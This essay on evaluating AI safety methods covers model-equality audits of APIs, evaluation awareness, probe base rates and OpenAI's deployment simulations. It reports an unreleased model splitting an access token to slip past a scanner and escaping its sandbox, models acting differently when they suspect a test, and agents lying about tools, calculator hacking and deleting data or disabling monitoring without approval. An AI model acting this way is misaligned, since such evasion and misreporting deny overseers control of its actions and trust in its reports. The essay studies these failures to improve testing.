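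The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests the chips processed together and whether debugging tools were on. Any testbed that attaches measuring code to a model could hide a fault in the same way. In the GLM-5.1 enclave trial, the library that recorded activations turned off a shortcut in the serving software, so a fault in that shortcut would have disappeared during measurement.

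Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, even with access to both its test systems and its live service. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The postmortem is about the quality of answers and gives no evidence that the faults weakened any safeguard, but a filter or probe running on the same servers could fail in similar ways.

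### Failures that the tests did not cover

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that the results of its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. An outside team with an exact copy of the model and the same tests would have missed the problem too.

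Tests can also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught.

In one case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. In another case, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. After an hour, the model found a way out of its sandbox and made the GitHub submission. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but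 other participants had already seen the method and later used it.

A half-hour test would not have revealed the GitHub problem. Short tests can also make a safeguard that checks one action at a time look more effective than it is, because each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence does not.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews entire sessions. When it replayed a small set of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It also reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. OpenAI concludes that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored deployment. This suits a company that wants to deploy its models, but the incidents support it. Developers could also supply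 a shared testbed with tests built from real failures, which would reveal less than the internal records.

### How to tell whether two endpoints serve the same model

An outside tester who cannot inspect a service can still compare its answers with those of a test copy. Individual answers will differ even if the model is the same, because models generate text partly at random. The tester therefore has to compare many answers and decide whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

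Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference copy and to an endpoint, an address that accepts requests for a model. For two answers *y* and *y′* to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y′*) = number of positions *i* where *yᵢ* = *y′ᵢ*

It then combines three averages:

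*D* = average *k* within the reference answers + average *k* within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average *k* between the two groups

Suppose two reference answers match at 10 positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers. If a reference answer and an endpoint answer also match at 10 positions on average, *D* is 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0. If they match at only 7, *D* is 6, which suggests that the two sources have different distributions of answers. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recompute *D* each time. *D* is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

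Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for instance by storing the weights less precisely or adding a watermark to the text. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, accepting either level of precision as faithful. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the text from its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original model's as that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider heard of the results before publication.

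A testbed could run the same test with its copy as the reference and the live service as the endpoint. Both would need the same system prompt and settings. Otherwise, the test would detect differences in the prompt or settings, and the tester would not know whether the model differed too.

A detected difference also may not matter for a safety method. On a coding test, the distance between endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.392). But testers can choose to compare features that are more relevant to the method. If a host returned probe scores for both the copy and the service, the university team could check whether the scores were distributed differently.

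### Cheaper tests and their limits

A single audit cannot detect a change made the following week, and frequent audits become expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for endpoints that return the logarithms of their token probabilities. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat this several times. For each of the *n* tokens the endpoint lists, they average the log probability at two different times, *ā* and *b̄*, and compute

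*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|

An hourly check would cost an estimated $0.14 a year, against $146 for Model Equality Testing, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Monitoring 189 endpoints for more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Two of the providers contacted said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The main drawback is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities.

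*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need these probabilities. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the deliberate randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time, and a small change to its weights usually has no visible effect. On a border input, however, even a tiny change can make the model choose one of the two tokens every time. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one.

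With either method, a testbed's users could learn that an earlier result may no longer apply, but they couldn't tell whether the model was updated or the serving software changed.

Researchers have also adapted the tests to other situations. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint and ranks it among many answers from a reference copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026) also needs one answer per prompt, but scores it directly under the claimed model and allows for legitimate differences in how providers run a model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from patterns in their one-word answers, such as which numbers they return most often when asked for a random one. According to *AgentProv* (2026), agents are harder to check because their services often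 return only an action, and the provider's own prompts alter the wording.

All these tests can miss a substitution. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues set up their own endpoints, some of which secretly served another model. Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% of the substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider might further avoid detection by recognising test questions and answering them with the right model, or by mixing answers from two models.

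Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5, and found 17 of them in use in 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed an identity check. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's official service but only about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher who used a reseller without checking it would have thought the model was safer than it was.

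A cooperative developer can offer stronger evidence that a test copy matches the live service. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare output distributions with checks that use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. With the same seed, a reference copy should choose nearly the same tokens as the service, so an auditor can compare them one by one.

### When the model recognises a test

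A copy can match the live service in every layer and still behave differently if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The model might follow the rules more carefully than it would with real users, and testers would then underestimate the risk.

The easiest way to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested is to look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning. Apollo Research got its 52% rate for GPT-5.5 this way. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, so Anthropic also searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. A later translation method, the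 natural language autoencoder, found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model had written nothing about it.

These figures, all published by May 2026, are not a ranking of the models. GPT-5.5's rate comes from a scenario that threatened its release, which might make any model suspicious. The activation methods may also be detecting something other than awareness, and nobody has correct answers to check their results against.

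A high rate of test awareness does not by itself mean that the results are wrong. GPT-5.5 answered correctly despite suspecting a test. To measure how much awareness distorts results, researchers have to change the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

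The o3 result is the clearest evidence of a large distortion. In the first experiment, an ordinary test would have missed almost half of the covert actions that appeared without the remarks. However, o3 is a 2025 model, and editing a model's reasoning may affect its behaviour in ways unrelated to awareness.

Evaluators disagree about how far to generalise from such results. Apollo Research argues that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects the results of any black-box test. In its playbook, OpenAI treats awareness as one of several hazards, along with leaked answers and faulty tasks, that evaluators should check for each time and report next to the score. OpenAI's approach fits the GPT-5.5 case better, since the model's suspicions did not visibly change its answers. Apollo Research's assumption is more cautious for a model that may hide its suspicions,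 because a tester who finds no sign of awareness can't tell whether it is absent or hidden.

Believing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, as when Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation and published a harmful package. Testers therefore cannot correct for this just by adding a safety margin to every score.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get at least the model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and its activations. It also asks for "steerable" endpoints that let evaluators suppress the signals of awareness. If a developer uses such methods in its own tests, outsiders should get equivalent access unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo argues that safety training may stop a model from expressing a harmful goal without removing the goal, and that activations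 are harder to disguise than text.

This is a good argument for letting outsiders run the experiments that developers already run, but a weaker one for expecting white-box access to solve the problem. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, and suppressing awareness could have side effects of its own. Steering also adds another difference between the test copy and the live model. Apollo Research's work is evaluating models, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

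The university team should check whether its probe detects lies or the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the team can steer the test copy, it could suppress that suspicion, rerun the same cases and see whether the probe's scores drop. With less access, it could use inputs that look more like real use, such as the openings of past conversations. OpenAI has used these to reduce the clues that a model is being tested.

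### Rare failures among ordinary answers

Even if the copy and the service behave identically, a probe can look far better in a test than in use because bad answers are much rarer in service. Suppose that the university team's probe catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are bad, the share of alarms that are right is

0.9 *p* / (0.9 *p* + 0.01 (1 − *p*))

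The table applies this to 100,000 answers.

| Bad answers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 35 | about 32 | about 1,000 | 3.1% |

The first row is a typical test set, where half the answers are good and half are bad. The last row is an example of a service where bad answers are rare. The probe is equally good in both, but in the service about 97 of every 100 alarms are false.

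The probe could still be useful, depending on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm blocked an answer, the probe would block about 1,000 good answers to stop 32 bad ones. If each alarm instead sent the answer to a slower, more accurate check, only about 1% of the traffic would go through that check. Anthropic's weapons probe works this way.

For half of the alarms to be right at the rate in the last row, the probe has to catch 90% of the bad answers while flagging no more than about 0.03% of the good ones. A test on 1,000 good answers is too small to establish that, because even if the probe raises no false alarms, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, ten times too high. The team would need about 9,500 good answers without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is low enough, and those answers would have to resemble the ones in the live service.

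Measuring how many bad answers the probe catches is harder still. At a rate of 35 bad answers per 100,000, the team would have to review about 286,000 real answers to find 100 bad ones. Staged bad answers would be quicker to collect, but the model might detect that it is being tested.

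## Simulating deployment to measure the difference

A developer can replay its users' past conversations to a new model and count the bad replies, instead of staging bad answers. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared forecasts made this way with what OpenAI's models did after release. The researchers also replayed conversations to a model already in service, which let them measure how far a test copy's behaviour differs from the live model's on the same traffic.

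### From old conversations to a forecast

To forecast how a new model *X* will behave, the team starts from conversations with an older model *Y*.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have *X* write the next reply, in conditions as close to the live service as possible.
3. Search the new replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
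4. Grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The grading instructions stay fixed from here on.
5. After release, grade *X*'s real conversations in the same way and compare.

If *K* of *N* simulated replies show a certain misbehaviour, the forecast rate is

*r*(*X* → *Y*) = (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

The arrow runs from the model that writes the replies to the model whose users supplied the openings. The added ½ and 1 keep the rate above zero when no reply shows the misbehaviour, and otherwise hardly matter in a large sample. To compare two rates, such as a forecast and the rate observed after release, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric error

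max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the error is 2 whether the observed rate is 20 or 5.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so the four deployments allow three forecasts. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what it would have forecast. For GPT-5.4, it finalised its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. Eleven of these concern forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or advice on self-harm. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool.

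All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employee accounts, Enterprise accounts, the API and the coding agent Codex. The results therefore apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic, which probably has a smaller share of long and technical work than the whole.

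GPT-5 Thinking did the grading, and for the dishonesty categories it also read the model's written reasoning. Comparing the simulation with the live service would not expose all of this automated grader's mistakes. A grader that misses half of all fabricated facts will miss about half in both the simulation and the service, so the forecast can look accurate even though both measured rates are too low.

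### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a way to predict whether a new model would behave worse than the last one, which was to compare them on a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these kinds of content in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

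Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism. None of the models produced extremist content on the difficult prompts, so the prompts could not show a change in either direction, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. This is a weakness of the prompts, but it affects only one category. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and the prompts 7 of 10. With small changes included, the simulation scored 20 of 27 and the prompts 16 of 27.

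The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the observed rates across all 60 combinations of category and release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so a forecaster who simply repeated the previous release's rates would probably get a high correlation too.

Williams and colleagues therefore tested the simulation against exactly that guess. For each category, they scored a forecast *p* by how surprising it made the observed count of *K* cases in *N* replies:

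score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (*p*-value = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The error columns are calculated from the rounded rates.

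| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
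| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The average depends heavily on a few categories. Excluding the fabricated facts category would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. The null result is therefore only weak evidence that the simulation adds nothing, but it does show that the overall advantage was too small or too uneven to detect in one release.

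The simulation did better where rates had changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other 9. But this split favours the simulation, because the old rate's error is the size of the change, so the old rate does worst in the categories that changed most. Nobody can pick out those categories before release. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), emphasises the large changes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% success rate that corresponds to 12 of 13. Neither mentions that the simulation failed to beat the old rates overall.

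The team publicly registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later, it corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. One error had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

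| Forecasts | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | *p* = 0.64 | *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | *p* = 0.20 | *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | *p* = 0.66 | *p* = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues published all three rows. They do not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the forecasts in the first row were made before the release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative.

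### Calculator hacking

The worst error concerns a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, which called its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT's traffic during the period. Their automated audit found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. The original conversations didn't need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it in its own replies. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the team already knew existed.

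For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. After release, the team observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled.

### Separating the environment from the traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live service, or because people talk differently to the new model than to the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, using openings from its own users' conversations, which gave them three comparisons.

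| Error | Rates compared | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in service | The software, settings and tools around the model |
| Traffic | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on its own | The conversations |
| Full forecast | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 in service | Both |

The full ratio is the product of the other two:

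*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

Here *r*(5.4) is the rate in deployment. The two errors can cancel. For example, if a change in traffic doubles the forecast and a flaw in the environment halves it, the forecast is correct only by chance.

The environment caused the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so traffic can explain at most a factor of 2.5 and the environment accounts for at least a factor of 8. With the same model and the same conversations, the simulation showed the behaviour at no more than about an eighth of the live rate.

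Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the sampling pipeline (the software that feeds conversations to the model and collects its replies) differed from the one that served customers. They say they have since fixed this. They don't identify which difference suppressed calculator hacking, but since that behaviour consists of misusing a tool, a difference in the tool or its settings is an obvious possible cause.

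The result is encouraging for OpenAI's forecasts, because an engineering fault is easier to repair than a change in how people use a product, but it is less encouraging for outside testers. OpenAI had the weights, the system prompt and the serving software, and could compare its copy with the live service at any time. An outside host that has to reconstruct these layers would probably make larger errors and would have no rates from the live service to check them against.

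OpenAI has since repeated the environment comparison. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic had a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for forbidden content, which were largest in the rarest categories, but it could not explain several of the errors for misaligned behaviour.

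The live service also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although the largest changes came with new models. Edits to the system prompt during a deployment may explain some of the weekly variation. They had drawn conversation openings from a long period and later concluded that the most recent conversations might have worked better.

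### Can the model tell a simulation from the service?

The team used three checks, all with GPT-5.2, to see whether openings from real conversations keep a model from recognising a test. First, it showed complete conversations to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. Second, it had monitors search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. Third, it had monitors search the same reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

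| Measure | Live service | Simulation | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The close match between the first two columns is the important result. The contrast with the last column is less surprising, because the purpose-built tests include mathematics competitions and programming benchmarks, and the classifier relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. When it misclassified live conversations as tests, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. One set of about 6,000 samples, in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, also raised the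 26.8% figure considerably. The model mentioned being tested in 43.68% of those samples, while no other alignment test exceeded 14.05%.

These measures do not include activations, so they cannot rule out suspicions that GPT-5.2 neither wrote down nor recognised when asked. Suspicion would distort a forecast only if it arose at different rates in the simulation and in deployment, and the difference on these measures was small.

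### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying a chat is simpler than replaying an agent's work on software, because the agent may call tools hundreds of times and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. An unreleased model with access to real tools could also cause actual damage.

Williams and colleagues had another model make up the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had worked with Codex, replayed them to GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.4 play the tools. To make the responses realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 four aids:

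- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same answer, including the same temporary failures;
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where simple commands can really run;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

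This shows that the simulation fooled one judge after the team had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. OpenAI reports that the simulated session won 42% of the time in a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The agent had also changed, so it's unclear whether the newer judge was better at detecting simulations or the newer agent was harder to simulate.

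A simulated session can also be convincing without the simulation giving the correct rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated Codex sessions as in real ones. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a check on a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation indicated that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. Both results concern OpenAI's employees, who may give agents different work and wider permissions than customers do.

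To do the same, an outside host would need recorded sessions and the matching code, which usually only the developer or its customers have. The host would also have to make sure that "read-only" access doesn't allow writes.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers do not have ChatGPT's logs, so the team repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats. WildChat's creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the rates in deployment.

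The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes WildChat useful for a rough idea of which failures are common and which are rare, but unreliable for choosing between similar models. Grading without the model's reasoning, as an outsider would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, but this increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115).

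Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in deployment, even though they predate the behaviour. But for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour, so the two were probably averaged differently. Larger errors in these categories are plausible either way, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

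Sheahan and Carroll also ran a version that anyone with ordinary API accounts could repeat. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking check each reply for misalignment. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing program, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.973). They warn that both methods may be measuring general quality rather than the serious dangers that Petri looks for. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, produced nearly the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out that bias.

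An outsider who wants to forecast rates, not just rank models, still faces two obstacles. OpenAI's staff replayed WildChat through the company's own systems. An outsider using the API would lack ChatGPT's system prompt and tools, which would add an environment error of unknown size. The outsider also cannot check the forecast after release unless the developer publishes the rates it observes.

### Failures that a simulation can miss

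A simulation can only measure behaviours common enough to appear in its sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this in the calculation, but that helps only if old conversations can trigger the failure, and a new tool may create risks that no past user could have encountered.

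Even for more common behaviour, a clean result depends on assumptions. The team found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's live traffic and inferred that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. In 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that threshold would appear about 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. The inference therefore holds if the audit never overlooks something that appears at least ten times. The study's only evidence that the audit can spot something new is that it found calculator hacking.

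The simulation stops after one reply, so it cannot show a model giving in after a user presses it over several turns, or growing more flattering as the conversation goes on. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but this may be partly because a grader can judge the listed categories from a single reply.

Graders that read the model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning staying honest and legible. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer the model's behaviour from its reasoning. If that continues, the same grader could record fewer lies from a newer model that lies just as often.

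A forecast is useful as a check only if somebody compares it with the outcome. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to make such checks a priority. Everyone who wrote the study worked for OpenAI, which also owns the conversations, the models and the grader, so the public has to rely on the company's account of the results on private traffic.

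### Testing a safety method this way

To test a safety method, an experimenter would compare a model with and without the method, using the same openings and environment. Williams and colleagues instead compared one model with another. A forecast that GPT-5.4 will lie about its tools 198 times in 100,000 replies does not show whether the university team's probe would catch the lies.

A probe or filter leaves the reply unchanged until it raises an alarm, so one set of replies is enough. The grader labels every reply as good or bad, the probe scores the same replies, and the team counts how many bad replies the probe flags and how many good ones it flags by mistake. The simulation is especially suited to counting these mistakes because nearly all of 100,000 simulated replies to real users would be good, which is about ten times the 9,500 good replies the team needs.

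Other methods change the reply itself, such as a protective instruction, a change to training or steering the activations. These need two sets of replies, one with the method *M* and one without. The effect on a given misbehaviour is

*r*(*X* + *M* → *Y*) / *r*(*X* → *Y*)

A value of 0.5 means the method halves the rate. If the copy shows a behaviour at a third of its real rate both with and without the method, the factor of three cancels. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's live rates. The errors do not cancel if the method and the environment interact, as they might if the method is an instruction about honest tool use and a tool works differently in the copy.

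A ratio also doesn't help when the copy hardly shows the behaviour. At the simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000, 100,000 replies would give the team about two cases of calculator hacking on which to try its method, compared with 35 in the same amount of live traffic. Lying about tools is common enough to test. With 100,000 replies in each set, a method that halves the rate would reduce the count from roughly 200 to 100, far more than chance would explain. For unsafe advice on self-harm, at 3.7 per 100,000, the count would fall from about four to two, which could easily be chance.

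If the team trained its probe on labels from the same grader that scores the test, the probe could learn the grader's mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them, so human reviewers should check a sample of the labels. Testing many categories also produces false discoveries. OpenAI marks a change in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of comparisons, and at that level about two of 20 categories would appear to change by chance.

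To show what the new method adds, the developer should keep its existing filters on when generating both sets of replies. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports simulated rates for the model alone and expects lower rates in deployment.

Ordinary conversations contain few determined attackers, so a jailbreak filter would still need testing by people who try to break it. The simulation also ends after one reply, so it would not show whether users whose answer is blocked rephrase the question and get one.

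With an open-weight model and WildChat, the university team could run the whole comparison itself, including the parts that need activations. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the probe on its private conversations and send back the counts. The developer could then check the result in deployment, as OpenAI did for its forecasts. It could switch the probe on for a random half of the traffic and compare the rates of bad replies in the two halves.
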